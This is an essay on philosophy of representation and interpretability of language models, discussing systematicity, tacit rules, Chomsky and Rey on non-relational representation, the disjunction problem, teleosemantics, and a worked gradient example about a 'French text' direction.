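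Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a scheme much like the slots and thought it hopeless. Suppose a duck sits on a capybara while a goose sits on a turtle. The top slot then holds duck + goose and the bottom slot holds capybara + turtle, as they would if the duck were on the turtle and the goose on the capybara. In their own example, the scheme represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" the same way as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Adding a feature for every combination, such as *duck on capybara while goose on turtle*, would distinguish these cases, but the network would need about as many features as a language has sentences.

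The formula avoids this if the network can apply it again to its own results. Write d, c, g and t for the four animals, let A and B keep vectors the same length, and treat each pair as a unit:

A(Ad + Bc) + B(Ag + Bt) = AAd + ABc + BAg + BBt.

Swapping the capybara and the turtle gives AAd + ABt + BAg + BBc, which is generally a different vector. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme like this for tree structures and suggest looking for it in real networks.

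Wattenberg and Viégas also note that because Ad and Bd point in different directions, a sparse autoencoder trained on such activations would probably list "duck on top" and "duck underneath" as two unrelated dictionary entries. They call these duplicates echo features. Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected that a feature like "John as subject" has nothing in common with "John as object" except the spelling of its label. That is true of the dictionary entries, but the network may well build both from one duck vector, in which case it has structure that the dictionary doesn't show. When Wattenberg and Viégas wrote, it was still an open question whether real networks produce echo features in this way. An experimenter could investigate by training a network on a new animal only in the top position and testing whether it can handle that animal underneath.

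### Systematicity and the dilemma for networks

That experiment would test *systematicity*, the property on which *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* bases its main argument against networks as theories of the mind. A capacity is systematic if having one part of it means having related parts too. No native speaker of English can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who has memorized a phrase book can easily have gaps like this, because each line can be learned without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought animals were probably systematic too. It would be odd to find a creature that could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse.

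If thoughts have parts, we should expect systematicity, since "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" use the same parts in a different order. A network of labelled nodes can have a node for one thought and none for its reverse. A designer could always include both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that the designer must still explain what ensures that every mind follows this policy. The only mechanism they knew of was a system of structured symbols.

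*Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If they cannot explain systematicity, they have no adequate theory of the mind's architecture. If they explain it by building a system of structured symbols out of network parts, they have described a way to implement the classical theory, not an alternative to it. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that networks could implement such a system. A network can implement a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

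Connectionists responded by designing networks that handle structure. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists proposals by Jordan Pollack, Paul Smolensky, David Chalmers and others, and says it is generally unclear whether any of them meets the challenge. *Systematicity*, an experimental comparison, reports psychological data that support the purely structural generalizations on which Fodor and Pylyshyn relied. Feedforward and simple recurrent networks, two common types, generalized less than people did, but tensor networks, which can process relations, did not have this limitation. A defender of the classical view can answer that a tensor network succeeds because it implements symbol structures.

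A network may implement a system of structured symbols. That would be a problem for someone who offers networks as a rival theory of human thought, but it need not be one for an interpretability researcher. If a language model turned out to implement such a system, it would explicitly represent things in Pylyshyn's sense, and researchers would want to know how the implementation works. The dilemma does rule out describing a network as free of symbols while explaining its abilities through states that combine as symbols do.

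Newer networks have also weakened the argument. Griffiths and colleagues report in their review that these networks can, to some degree, combine familiar elements in new ways without being given a symbol system. Training on human text may supply part of the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, because the people who wrote the text use language systematically. This wouldn't completely satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted to explain why gaps never occur, because an ability learned from examples can have gaps where the examples don't cover a case. Good performance also doesn't show which side of the dilemma a model falls on. The argument now seems most useful as a reason to check whether trained activations have anything like R. Wattenberg and Viégas's survey contains many more proposals for how activations might have it than findings that they do have it.

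### Explicit data and compiled rules

A system can encode its data explicitly without encoding the rules it applies to them. Pylyshyn thought that people probably parse sentences this way. He knew of no argument that the mind explicitly encodes the rules of grammar, but he saw good evidence that it explicitly encodes a sentence's tree structure, including some of the intermediate stages. He argued that certain facts about all human languages can only be stated in terms of the tree. For example, English speakers reject "Who did you see Mary and?" To explain why, a linguist has to treat "Mary and who" as a unit from which a speaker may not remove one half, so the unit must be available to the system.

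Pylyshyn compared the rules to a compiled program. Once a program has been compiled into machine operations, the computer no longer consults the programmer's text. Pylyshyn regarded whether the rules are consulted as a factual question, and thought the answer could have been yes. His colleague Ed Stabler had written a parser that stored Chomsky's principles of syntax and looked them up as it worked.

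A network's weights can fairly be compared to compiled rules, more so than its activations can be compared to data. In the French example, the later neuron's weights amount to the rule "if the French value is above 1, raise the scores of French words", but no part of the network reads this rule or could compare it with another.

The philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) argues in *Inexplicit Information* that a system can have a rule either by storing it in memory, where the system can reason with it and revise it, or by executing it. A system that merely executes a rule, he says, represents it only in the degenerate sense in which a rubber band represents "if pulled, then stretch". He anticipates the objection that the program may be stored as a file on a disk, and replies that the file is data for the interpreter that runs the program, and the program itself has no access to it. Likewise, a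 network's weights are numbers in a chip's memory, but they are data for the software that multiplies matrices. Within a single run, then, the weights belong to the functional architecture, together with multiplication and ReLU.

Activations resemble Pylyshyn's explicit data less closely, though there is some evidence in their favour. Wattenberg and Viégas cite work on BERT, a language model from 2018, which found that the distance between two words in a sentence's syntax tree can be recovered from their activations in a middle layer. A relation among the vectors thus mirrors a relation among the words, as F requires. But the fact that researchers can recover the tree doesn't show that BERT uses it, so the causal condition may not be met. The value of a French neuron is a single number with no parts, and at best it corresponds to one basic symbol.

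A rule can also get into the activations. When a user writes "from now on, put adjectives before nouns" and the model does so, the weights have not changed, so the activations must carry the instruction in some form. Pylyshyn's mapping tests whether they carry it with its parts and structure intact.

### What a list of features would miss

If a network's weights execute rules that the network does not represent, a complete list of its features would leave those rules out. Lewis Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, develops this objection in his Alignment Forum post on the strong feature hypothesis. He accepts that networks represent many things as directions. The strong hypothesis adds that they represent everything this way and that each direction has one meaning people can understand. On that view, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the entire computation,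 and researchers could make sure a model is safe by checking the catalogue for dangerous entries.

Smith first doubts that a longer list of features is always better. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A dictionary with room for more than six entries might instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle" and "blue square". It would have more features but would no longer show how the network combines colours and shapes. He also expects some directions to have no meaning outside the program. A variable that counts how often a procedure has repeated is important to the program but corresponds to nothing in the input or the output, so a researcher who only looks at the texts on which it is active may never understand it.

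His main argument concerns what a system represents only tacitly, an idea he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett had heard the designer of a chess program say of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program had many levels of explicit representation, but none contained anything that meant "I should get my queen out early".

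Cummins works out several ways in which this could happen:

- The program considers its weakest pieces first and moves on to a stronger piece only if it finds no good move. Its designer tuned the scoring for later stages of the game, where aggressive moves are valuable. Few early moves score well, so the program soon reaches the queen.
- The program tries to control the centre of the board, and does it badly. Good opponents exploit this until only the queen can protect its knights. The early queen moves then depend on how the opponents play as much as on the program.
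- The program executes an instruction to bring the queen out early, but does not represent it. Cummins thinks we should resist saying that such a program believes it should move its queen, because the instruction is unavailable as a premise for reasoning and no evidence could lead the program to revise it.

Pylyshyn also warns against checking only the text of a chess program. A rule to bring out the highest-rated piece might lead the program to construct the goal "deploy the queen" during the game, which would make the goal explicit. For a network, this means looking at activations on many inputs before concluding that it represents something only tacitly.

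A language model could be like the program that loses control of the centre. Suppose a model nearly always addresses French speakers with the formal "vous". It might have a direction for formality, or it might copy the user's pronoun, which is usually "vous". If it is copying, "it prefers to be formal" predicts its behaviour well until more users write "tu", and no search through its features will find the preference.

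Smith's own example is AlphaZero, a chess system that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it prefers one move to another because of a search 200 moves deep, it represents the choice explicitly at some point, but it may not represent the reasons anywhere. He also argues that not every step can depend on consulting an explicit representation. A player who chooses a move by consulting an inner picture of the board still has to choose a move on that inner board, so at some stage the system must act without consulting another representation.

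This last argument is sound, but it weakens the strong feature hypothesis less than Smith suggests. Its defenders can agree that weights turn one feature into the next without representing how, and still claim that every intermediate result is a feature. Pylyshyn's explanations by rules and representations similarly stop at a functional architecture. The chess cases are more of a problem for the catalogue, because what the system tends to pursue, which matters for safety, need not be among the intermediate results. But these cases show only that this is possible. AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that its designers added, and Smith says he would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. He has since written that he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong, although he still considers sparse autoencoders useful for exploring what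 a network does.

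## Chomsky on representations that need not be of anything

Pylyshyn thought that the symbol NP in a speaker's mind refers to noun phrases. Chomsky, whose theories Pylyshyn was discussing, believed that speakers' minds actually contain noun phrases, and that nothing in those minds needs to be *about* noun phrases. He used the word "representation" without implying that a representation must be of something, so these two beliefs are compatible, though they can seem to conflict under the word's usual meaning.

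### Realism about internal structure

Chomsky's *Rules and Representations* (1980) treats the structures behind human intelligence as systems of rules and representations. Chomsky called these structures "mental organs" and hoped to bring their study into the natural sciences. On this view, a linguist who posits a rule is making a claim about the structure of speakers' minds.

The structure that matters most for language is what Chomsky calls an I-language, the procedure in one person's brain that generates expressions and gives each its sound, structure and meaning. In *Explaining Language Use*, Chomsky (1992) argued that theories of this procedure had better support than anything neurologists could say about language. Experimenters had recorded different electrical responses in the brain to normal sentences and to four kinds of deviant sentence, including some that broke phrase-structure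 rules. He thought these recordings would be mere curiosities without a linguistic theory that explained how the kinds differ. Nineteenth-century chemists had been in a similar position, working out the structure of molecules long before physicists could explain chemical bonds.

Some scientists at the time regarded those molecular structures as devices for calculating reactions, and one can take the same view of grammar. The philosopher Georges Rey asked Chomsky why the parts of a grammar should be any more real than lines of longitude. Chomsky replied in *Chomsky and His Critics* (Antony and Hornstein 2003). Geographers could measure longitude from Paris instead of Greenwich without changing any predictions. But two accounts of how a speaker builds sentences can make different predictions about other constructions, other languages and how children learn, so one can turn out to be false.

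### Representation without "of"

*What are Linguistic Representations?* (Adger, 2021) quotes the clearest statement of Chomsky's second commitment, from *New Horizons in the Study of Language and Mind* (2000). Chomsky says that "representation" in Marr's theory of vision "is not to be understood relationally". He extends this to language, arguing that linguistic structures play a part in interpretation, thought and action, and that there is no reason to look for any further relation between them and the world.

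In his reply to the philosopher Frances Egan, Chomsky argues that even the representations in Marr's theory of vision need not be of anything. The theory posits internal "edges" that normally occur when there is an edge in front of the viewer, but Chomsky points out that experimenters often study vision by flashing images on a screen, with no edged object present. People also see motion when two lights flash in turn, and depth in a flat drawing. The theory has to explain all these cases with the same internal states. If we define a state's content as whatever normally accompanies it, he argues, the definition will cover only some of what the theory is about.

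In the 1992 paper, Chomsky also says that another organism could in principle have the same I-language as a human speaker, as a state of its brain, but connected to systems that use it for moving around. He says the state counts as a language only because of the systems it is connected to. In that organism, the states we call noun phrases would help it move around, and it would be odd to insist that they were still about noun phrases.

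Chomsky separates the sense in which scientists say that a system is internally represented from the relational sense in which a photograph represents a landscape. When researchers connected an animal's optic nerve to its auditory pathway early in life, for example, they reported that the auditory cortex took on a representation normally found in the visual cortex. They meant an internal structure that the animal uses in visual tasks. Chomsky allows that a version of the relational sense may suit animal cognition, if processes in an animal's brain match features of its surroundings one to one, but he doesn't think it suits human language.

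Slezak (2007) argues that the philosopher Michael Devitt based a long critique of Chomskyan linguistics on an intentional conception of representation that Chomsky rejects, and that similar errors occur throughout cognitive science.

### A noun phrase in the mind

Chomsky's 1992 paper discusses three sentences:

- The young man thinks he is a genius.
- He thinks the young man is a genius.
- His mother thinks the young man is a genius.

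In the first sentence "he" can be the young man, and in the second it has to be someone else. Linguists explain this by how the words group together, not by their order, because in the third sentence "his" also comes before "the young man" and can still refer to him. When a pronoun is the whole subject, it cannot refer to the same person as a noun phrase inside the phrase that the subject combines with. In the second sentence, "he" is the whole subject and "the young man" is inside that phrase. In the third, the subject is "his mother" and the pronoun is only part of it, so the restriction does not apply.

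This explanation requires the speaker's mind to treat "the young man" as one unit and "his mother" as another. In that sense the mind contains noun phrases, but one can understand this claim in two ways.

On the relational reading, a state in the speaker stands for something separate from it, a noun phrase, as a dot on a map stands for a town. The state is correct if the words form a noun phrase and mistaken otherwise.

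On the non-relational reading, the noun phrase is a part of the speaker's complex brain state that the grammar treats as a unit. The letters "NP" in a linguistics book refer to it, as the letter "H" in a chemistry book refers to hydrogen. The noun phrase itself doesn't refer to anything, just as the hydrogen in a glass of water doesn't.

The explanation of the pronouns is the same on both readings. It depends on which words form a unit and where the unit sits in the sentence, not on what the unit stands for.

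"The young man" also seems to be about a young man, which is a different relation. Chomsky observes that the pronouns behave in the same way if we replace the phrase with "the average man", although no such person exists. He also compares "There is a flaw in the argument, but it was quickly found" with "The argument is flawed, but it was quickly found". The opening clauses mean the same, but "it" can stand for the flaw in the first sentence and only for the argument in the second. This difference would be hard to explain if pronouns simply picked out things in the world, since any flaw exists in both cases. Chomsky accepts theories that pair expressions with "semantic values", but he takes these values to be further internal objects and so regards such theories as a kind of syntax. He says that people use words to refer to things, and that it is a mistake to conclude that the words themselves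 refer to them.

Rey mostly agrees with Chomsky about this second relation. They disagree about whether the state in the speaker represents a noun phrase.

### Rey's unicorns

In Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview With Georges Rey*, Rey says he agrees about 95 per cent with Chomsky's view that linguistics should study internal states. But he thinks Chomsky's own theories need intentional content. He starts from the idea that mental processes are computations over representations. In Marr's theory, the visual system starts with representations of light intensity on the retina and computes representations of edges, then surfaces, then objects. Rey thinks a theory of grammar should likewise describe computations over representations of words and phrases.

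He then asks where these words and phrases are. The sound waves contain nothing that corresponds to the words people hear, and Rey doesn't think the words are in the brain either. He compares them to the white triangle that people see in the Kanizsa figure, a drawing of three black discs with wedges cut out of them. There is no white triangle on the page or in the viewer's brain, but the brain contains a representation of one. Rey believes that it represents words and noun phrases in the same way, and that they don't exist either. Adger reports that in his 2020 book, *Representation of Language*, Rey groups noun phrases with unicorns and Zeus as nonexistent things that people can represent.

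According to Rey, Chomsky rejected intentional content because he assumed it must be a relation to an external object. Franz Brentano, who revived the idea of intentionality in the nineteenth century, had taken thoughts about things that do not exist as the standard case. Chomsky could therefore have kept both his internalism and intentional content.

This diagnosis fits some of Chomsky's arguments well. Flashed images and flat drawings are a problem for anyone who defines content by what normally accompanies a state, but they suit Rey, who can say that the viewer represents an edge where there is none. His theory would then treat the normal and abnormal cases alike, as Chomsky demanded.

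Rey has two further arguments, the first about perception. Adger quotes him as holding that a brain responds only to local physical properties of its surroundings, and being a noun phrase is not one of these. Yet children hear the noises around them as words and phrases. Rey concludes that the perceptual system and the grammar need a "common coin", which intentional content supplies. His second argument is about error. He wants a theory of vision to explain both why people usually see things accurately and why they sometimes experience illusions. To call something an illusion is to say that it misrepresents the world, which a state that is about nothing cannot do.

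Rey also accuses Chomsky of confusing things with their representations. Voicing is the vibration of the vocal cords that distinguishes *g* from *k*, and linguists write it "+voice". Rey complains that Chomsky uses this expression both for something in the brain and for a feature of a sound, which cannot be the same thing. Using "feature" for both a direction in a network and a property of the text is the same mistake.

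### Chomsky's reply

Chomsky responds to the last point by saying that linguists talk loosely. For instance, they use "phone" to mean an internal element, a movement of the mouth, or the resulting sound, which does no harm if they distinguish the three in their technical work. In his theory, +voice is in the brain. The motor system uses it to produce movements, these movements produce different sounds depending on the circumstances, and phoneticians study how this happens.

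Chomsky thinks that calling any of this "intentional content" would explain nothing, because Rey hasn't said what intentional content is. Newton complained that the Aristotelians merely named phenomena they did not understand, and Chomsky believes Rey is doing the same. Rey recalls that the two also exchanged about a hundred pages of email, which he found largely fruitless.

Chomsky's demand for an explanation is a serious one, since Rey's comparison with unicorns makes it harder to satisfy. If there are no noun phrases, they can't cause a state or be present when it occurs, so neither relation can explain why the state represents a noun phrase rather than a verb phrase. Rey could answer that this depends on the state's role in the grammar, but Chomsky can then ask what content adds to that role. Still, Rey uses content to distinguish accurate perception from illusion, and the lack of a definition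 doesn't show that nothing serves this purpose.

### Adger's defence

In the interview, Rey says that John Collins and David Adger defend Chomsky's view better than Chomsky does. Adger, a linguist at Queen Mary University of London, starts with the history of the word "representation". Before Chomsky, linguists such as Zellig Harris built their descriptions up from recorded speech, so their symbols did represent properties of utterances. In 1955, Chomsky reversed the procedure. He gave each level of a grammar its own symbols and ways of combining them, then added rules that map one level onto another. For example, the symbol /p/ appears in both "pill" and "spill", and a rule maps it to two different sounds because English speakers release a puff of air only in "pill". Adger argues that Chomsky kept the word "representation" after giving up the theory that had justified it, and that linguists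 have since used the word to mean a structure that the grammar generates.

This explains how linguists talk, but the structures might still have content. Adger addresses that possibility more directly in his argument about what these structures are. Rey had written that people have ghosts "in the mind" in the sense that they think about ghosts, and that it would be lunacy to infer that there are ghosts in the brain. In an earlier version of his paper, Adger replies that ghosts are the wrong comparison. A linguist may think about T, the element that carries the past tense in "Lilly jumped", but other speakers don't. When they say the sentence, their mental state has T as a component but is about Lilly, if it is about anything.

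That deals with the example of ghosts but not with Marr's edges. People watching a tennis match don't think about edges, yet Rey would say that their visual systems represent them, and he can say the same about T. Adger needs to show that hearing can be explained without appealing to content, and he tries to do so by following a sentence from the ear to the grammar.

The first step in this account is transduction, a physical process that turns sound into a state the grammar can use. Adger cites an experiment by Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues on premature babies. The babies' language areas responded strongly to the very small acoustic difference between *b* and *g*, but not to the much larger difference between male and female voices. Rats showed the opposite pattern. Adger takes this as evidence that human brains are built to turn speech sounds into states that differ as phonological features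 do. Those states select words from memory, and the grammar combines the words into a structure if it can.

English speakers reject his example "Which woman did you wonder when left?" even though they recognize every word. To build a structure for the sentence, the grammar would have to connect "which woman" to the subject position of "left", but it does not allow that kind of connection across a clause boundary. It therefore produces no structure, and the sentence sounds wrong. This explanation does not require anything in the hearer to detect a noun phrase in the sound waves.

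This seems a good answer to Rey's argument from perception. If every step from sound to structure is either transduction or computation, the grammar and the ear do not need a common medium. But the evidence is uneven. The experiment with the babies bears only on the first step. It shows that their brains distinguish the two sounds, but not that a grammar uses the difference. Adger says that linguists understand much less about syntactic features.

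Chomsky also claims a little more than his argument supports. He concludes that linguistic structures are not representations of anything, but he grants that it would be coherent to say they were and argues only that it is unnecessary. This gives linguists a reason to leave content out of their explanations, but doesn't prove that the structures have no content.

### Mistakes

Adger also mentions the sentence "The old man the boats". Most readers get stuck because they take "man" as a noun, but here it is a verb and "the old" is its subject. Rey can say that these readers wrongly represented "the old man" as a noun phrase. Adger can say that they selected the noun "man", which is more common than the verb, and that their grammar then failed to build a structure from the rest of the sentence. On Adger's account, parsing can fail without any state being false.

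Not every mistake runs into an obstacle like this. Suppose someone says "She pointed at the sky" and a friend hears "She pointed at this guy". The friend's grammar builds a well-formed structure, and an explanation that ends there would describe the mishearing in the same terms as correct hearing. The friend has made a mistake only in relation to what the speaker said. A defender of Chomsky can reply that the friend misunderstood although none of the friend's internal states was false. Chomsky himself holds that people, not their minds or brains, have thoughts and refer to things. This position is consistent, but it leaves such mistakes for some other theory to explain, so it will satisfy only those who think a theory of grammar should not try to explain them.

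### Why linguists still talk relationally

Linguists say that speakers represent sentences *as* this or that, which needs explaining if linguistic structures are not about anything. In a 2014 paper that Adger quotes, the philosopher Collins proposes that linguists use "dyadic representational talk" to state generalizations about "monadic, non-relational states". A dyadic expression, such as "represents", relates two things, while a monadic one describes a single thing by itself. Similarly, "This bag weighs five kilograms" relates the bag to a number, but nobody thinks that the bag's weight depends on a connection to that number.

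Relational talk is useful because it groups states that linguists can't yet group in any other way. Two speakers who hear "the young man" may have very different patterns of neural activity, and no one knows how to describe in biological terms what those patterns have in common. But linguists can say that both speakers represent the words as a noun phrase, and everyone in the field knows which kind of state they mean.

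Collins borrows a device from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to make this explicit. A picture of a unicorn isn't related to any unicorn, so we can call it a unicorn-picture and treat the hyphenated word as the name of a kind of picture. A representation of a noun phrase likewise becomes a noun-phrase-representation. If this is right, Rey's appeal to unicorns no longer shows that linguistic states have content, because we can describe the states without mentioning anything they are about. Adger agrees with Collins about the states but thinks the hyphens are unnecessary, since linguists already use "representation" for a kind of structure.

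Hyphenated terms work better for grammar than for pictures. Sorting unicorn-pictures from the rest requires some idea of what a unicorn is supposed to look like, whereas a linguist can identify noun-phrase-representations by the rules that apply to them, and could rename them without losing anything. Adger limits his claim accordingly and doesn't deny that a thought about Zeus, or about Chomsky, is intentional.

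### Pylyshyn's complaint

Pylyshyn shared Chomsky's realism but thought it was incomplete. He complained that Chomsky's writings did not acknowledge the difference between conforming to a rule and explicitly encoding it, and he could not see how Chomsky could remain "noncommittal". Chomsky had insisted, against sceptics about rules, that what a theory claims is separate from the evidence for it, and Pylyshyn was asking him to apply the same standard to his own claims.

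Chomsky could draw much of his answer from his later reply to Rey, who had asked why we should not say that speakers merely satisfy the rules of language. Chomsky points out that a falling rock satisfies Newton's laws simply because it has mass. But having mass does not explain how an insect navigates by keeping a running total of its movements, so scientists attribute a particular internal system to the insect. Chomsky thinks linguists should do the same for speakers.

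This separates speakers from Pylyshyn's planets but not from his example of early vision, which also depends on a specific internal structure but not on stored rules. Chomsky claims more than that a grammar fits what people say, since he allows that two different I-languages could generate the same expressions. But he does not expect a point-by-point match between theory and brain, such as a separate piece of neural tissue for storing variables. He could therefore say that a speaker has a rule when the brain carries out the procedure the theory describes, whether the brain looks the rule up or has it built in.

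That would be a definite claim and would answer the charge that he is noncommittal, but it would be much weaker than many readers would expect from the phrase "contains rules". Pylyshyn could still reasonably ask for more, because a brain that looks up its rules could differ from one that has them built in, for instance in how easily it could change them.

### What a feature claim would become

Chomsky did not apply any of this to features in language models. In these works, he came closest in the 1992 paper, where he remarked that it would be misleading, or worse, to say that a neural net sees a tree. But his usage is easy to extend to such features, and linguists already call the smallest parts of an I-language "features".

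In this usage, "direction v represents French text" would mean that the best theory of the network posits a type of state, a high value along v, and specifies what that state does in the network's computation. "French text" would be the name of that type of state.

Chomsky's realism would still make this a demanding claim. By itself, the choice to write the activation h in terms of v and u or in terms of single neurons is like the choice between the Paris and Greenwich meridians. But the later neuron in the example responds only to the value along v, and this is true of the network however we write h. Such a claim about a real model would be false if changing the value along v made no difference to what the model did next.

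Such a claim would explain why the later neuron gives the same output for two different activations, and why it stops activating when someone subtracts 2.0 v. If the French neuron in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* is a state of this type, its role in the computation would explain why the model predicted French less well when researchers held the neuron at zero. Researchers could also explain how the state arises, much as Adger explains hearing, by following the computation from the tokens to the value along v, and nothing in that computation needs to be about French.

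The claim could not explain why this state should be called "French text". Linguists take the term "noun phrase" from their theory of the system that contains noun phrases, so the theory supplies both the name and the role. Interpretability researchers usually label a direction after the texts on which it is active. On Chomsky's usage, such a label would only be a reminder of where the state tends to occur.

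In Chomsky's usage, the state also cannot be mistaken, because it has no content that could be false. Suppose the French neuron fires on the Mitterrand sentence and the model predicts a French word, but the sentence continues in English. A researcher could call the prediction wrong and explain it by the neuron's activity, but could not say that the state misrepresented the sentence as French.

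## What could make an activation be about something

Anyone who says that a network mistook one language for another is attributing content to one of its states, and needs an account of where that content comes from. Philosophers have proposed several such accounts, mostly with animals in mind. Each has to explain why a state is about one of its causes and not the others.

### The disjunction problem

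Suppose the researcher who labelled v "French text" gives the network a Spanish sentence with several accents, "El camión llegará mañana también". The value along v is 1.8, so the later neuron outputs 0.8 and raises the scores of French words. As with the Mitterrand sentence, the state is wrong if its content is "French text" and correct if its content is "accented text".

The content could also be "French text or accented Spanish", which again makes the state correct. We can remove any apparent error this way, by adding its cause to the content. If v responds to an English recipe for crème brûlée, we add English recipes with French names. But a state that is about everything that activates it can never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, Pylyshyn's co-author, called this the *disjunction problem*, because the rival content joins several properties with "or".

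Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use the example of seeing a dog to explain the problem. Seeing a dog causes a certain pattern of brain activity, and so does seeing a horse in poor light. If a pattern's causes determine what it represents, it is unclear why this one should represent dogs and misrepresent the horse. It is also unclear why it should represent the dog rather than the light reflected from the dog or the image on the retina, which are causes too. For v, the intermediate causes are letters, tokens and the activations of earlier layers.

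More testing won't remove the difficulty, because even a complete list of the sentences that raise the value along v would not show which of those increases are mistakes.

### Causes and correlations

On the simplest account, a state represents whatever it carries information about. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age because the two reliably go together. This kind of information is everywhere and does not require a mind.

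The value along v carries information about both French and accents, so we might say it is about whichever property matches it best. Suppose that of 100 sentences, 40 are French (36 of them with accents), 10 are Spanish with accents, and 50 are English without accents. Suppose also that the value along v is high for all the French and Spanish sentences and for none of the English ones.

| Proposed content | Sentences on which it matches the state |
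|---|---|
| French text | 90 |
| Accented text | 96 |
| French text or accented Spanish | 100 |

If we choose an activation's content by how well it fits, we will always end up with a disjunction, because we can extend a disjunction to cover any remaining cases. The cases we would have called errors then count as correct.

Fred Dretske, who did most to develop the informational approach, accepted that a state can carry information without representing anything. He proposed that a state acquires content during a learning period, when the system comes to rely on it because it indicates something. The state then has the function of indicating that thing and can fail to do so. If v's network had trained only on French and English, its response to the Spanish sentence would fall outside the learning period and could count as an error. But language models usually train on text in many languages,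 so v probably responded to Spanish during training as well. Even without any Spanish, nearly all the French text would have had accents, so it would be unclear whether v had learned to indicate French or accents.

Fodor's solution was to ask which responses depend on which. Badly lit horses cause the dog pattern only because dogs do, so if dogs stopped causing it, the horses would stop too. But a brain could stop confusing horses with dogs and still recognize dogs. By this test, the Spanish sentence is an error if v responds to it only because v responds to French. But if v works by detecting accents, its response to French depends on its response to accents, and the test seems to make accents the content. Similar reasoning can trace the content further back, from accents to tokens.

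### Functions and their history

Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s and Karen Neander later defended in a different form, holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of helping the organism respond to. This explains error because a state can have a function even when it fails to perform it, just as a heart that has stopped pumping still has the function of pumping blood. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) compares two traits of cats, their whiskers and their ability to represent birds. Cats can represent birds today because earlier cats that could do so ate better and left more offspring.

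Fodor objected that such histories don't determine a single content. If flies were the only small, dark, flying things around a frog's ancestors, then selection for catching flies was also selection for catching small, dark, flying things. Millikan looks at what the frog needs. Snapping helped its ancestors only when they caught food, so on her view the state that triggers the snap represents food. Neander looks at what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to, which is closer to something small, dark and moving. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a survey by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, report that the dispute continues.

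The two approaches can also disagree about what v represents. Raising the scores of French words helps the network only when French words are coming, so an account like Millikan's favours "French", which makes v's activation on the Spanish sentence an error. On an account like Neander's, what v represents depends on what the earlier component is there to respond to. That might be accents, in which case the activation is correct.

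Donald Davidson's "Swampman" is a problem for both. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. The duplicate behaves just like the original but has no evolutionary history, so on a strict reading of teleosemantics its states have no content. Similarly, a file of random numbers could happen to match the weights of a trained model. The two models would give identical answers, but on the same reading only the trained one could represent anything.

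### Structural correspondence and Shea's combination

A metro map represents the metro because the lines on it connect in the same way as the lines underground. Some philosophers think that internal states likewise represent a set of things if the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. According to Baker and colleagues, philosophers call this format "iconic", and machine-learning researchers study the same property under the name "equivariance".

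A single direction can't mirror relations between things. But if the network also had directions for Portuguese, Spanish and other languages, with similar languages close together, v could represent French because of its place in that arrangement. If a Spanish sentence then produced a high value along v, its activation would be in the wrong place.

Correspondences are easy to find. If the directions for Portuguese, Spanish and French lie in that order, they may match how much vocabulary the languages share, or the positions of Portugal, Spain and France from west to east. We have to know which of these the directions represent before we can call them inaccurate.

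Landau and Keren make a related objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that large models come to have similar representations because they all approximate one underlying reality. The main evidence comes from measuring how similar one model's activations are for every pair of inputs, doing the same for another model, and checking whether the two tables of similarities agree. Suppose two networks each have a value of 2 on a French sentence, 2 on an accented Spanish one and 0 on an English one. If we measure similarity by multiplying the values, both tables have 4 for French with Spanish and 0 for either with English. The tables match perfectly whether both networks are right about the Spanish sentence or both are wrong. Landau and Keren also describe a 2026 follow-up by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger models offer more opportunities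 for accidental agreement. When they corrected for this, much of the reported alignment disappeared, although some local similarity remained.

Nicholas Shea combines these ideas in his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*. On his account, a state has content when a system relies on the state's correlation with something, or on a structural correspondence, to do a job. The job can come from evolution, learning or design. The state represents whatever it is whose correlation or correspondence with the state explains how the system succeeds. Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but thinks he would acquire it as he learned from his successes and failures.

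If the network's job is to predict the next word, Shea's account gives a fairly good answer about v. Raising the scores of French words improves predictions on French text but not on accented Spanish, so v's correlation with French explains the success, and the response to the Spanish sentence is an error. But the precision of this answer depends on how precisely the job is described. For a system that predicts words, "French words are coming" explains the success at least as well as "this text is French".

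### Whether training can supply the history

Teleosemantics and Shea's account both require a history in which a state became established because of what it did. Language models have no ancestors, but they are trained, and a small calculation shows what training can contribute.

Suppose that the network only has to guess whether the next word is French, and that it always is in French text and never is elsewhere. The network assigns this the probability

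p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ka)),

where a is the later neuron's output and k is the strength of its connection to the guess. At first k is 0, so p is 0.5 for every sentence. Let y be 1 if the next word is French and 0 if it isn't. With the usual measure of prediction loss, the rate at which the loss changes as k increases is a(p − y). For one sentence of each kind this gives:

French: 1.0 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.5
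accented Spanish: 0.8 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.4
English: 0 × (0.5 − 0) = 0

The total for the 100 sentences is 40 × (−0.5) + 10 × 0.4 = −16. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Because the total is negative, gradient descent increases k.

The connection grew because the French sentences strengthened it more than the Spanish ones weakened it. If v had responded only to Spanish, k would have become negative. This history gives us a reason to prefer "French text" to "French text or accented Spanish", even though the latter fits the activations better. It is weaker evidence against "accented text", because the total for accented sentences alone is still −14. Relying on accents would therefore have helped, though the whole benefit would still have come from the French sentences. The history doesn't help us choose between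 "this text is French" and "the next word is French", because the two always occurred together.

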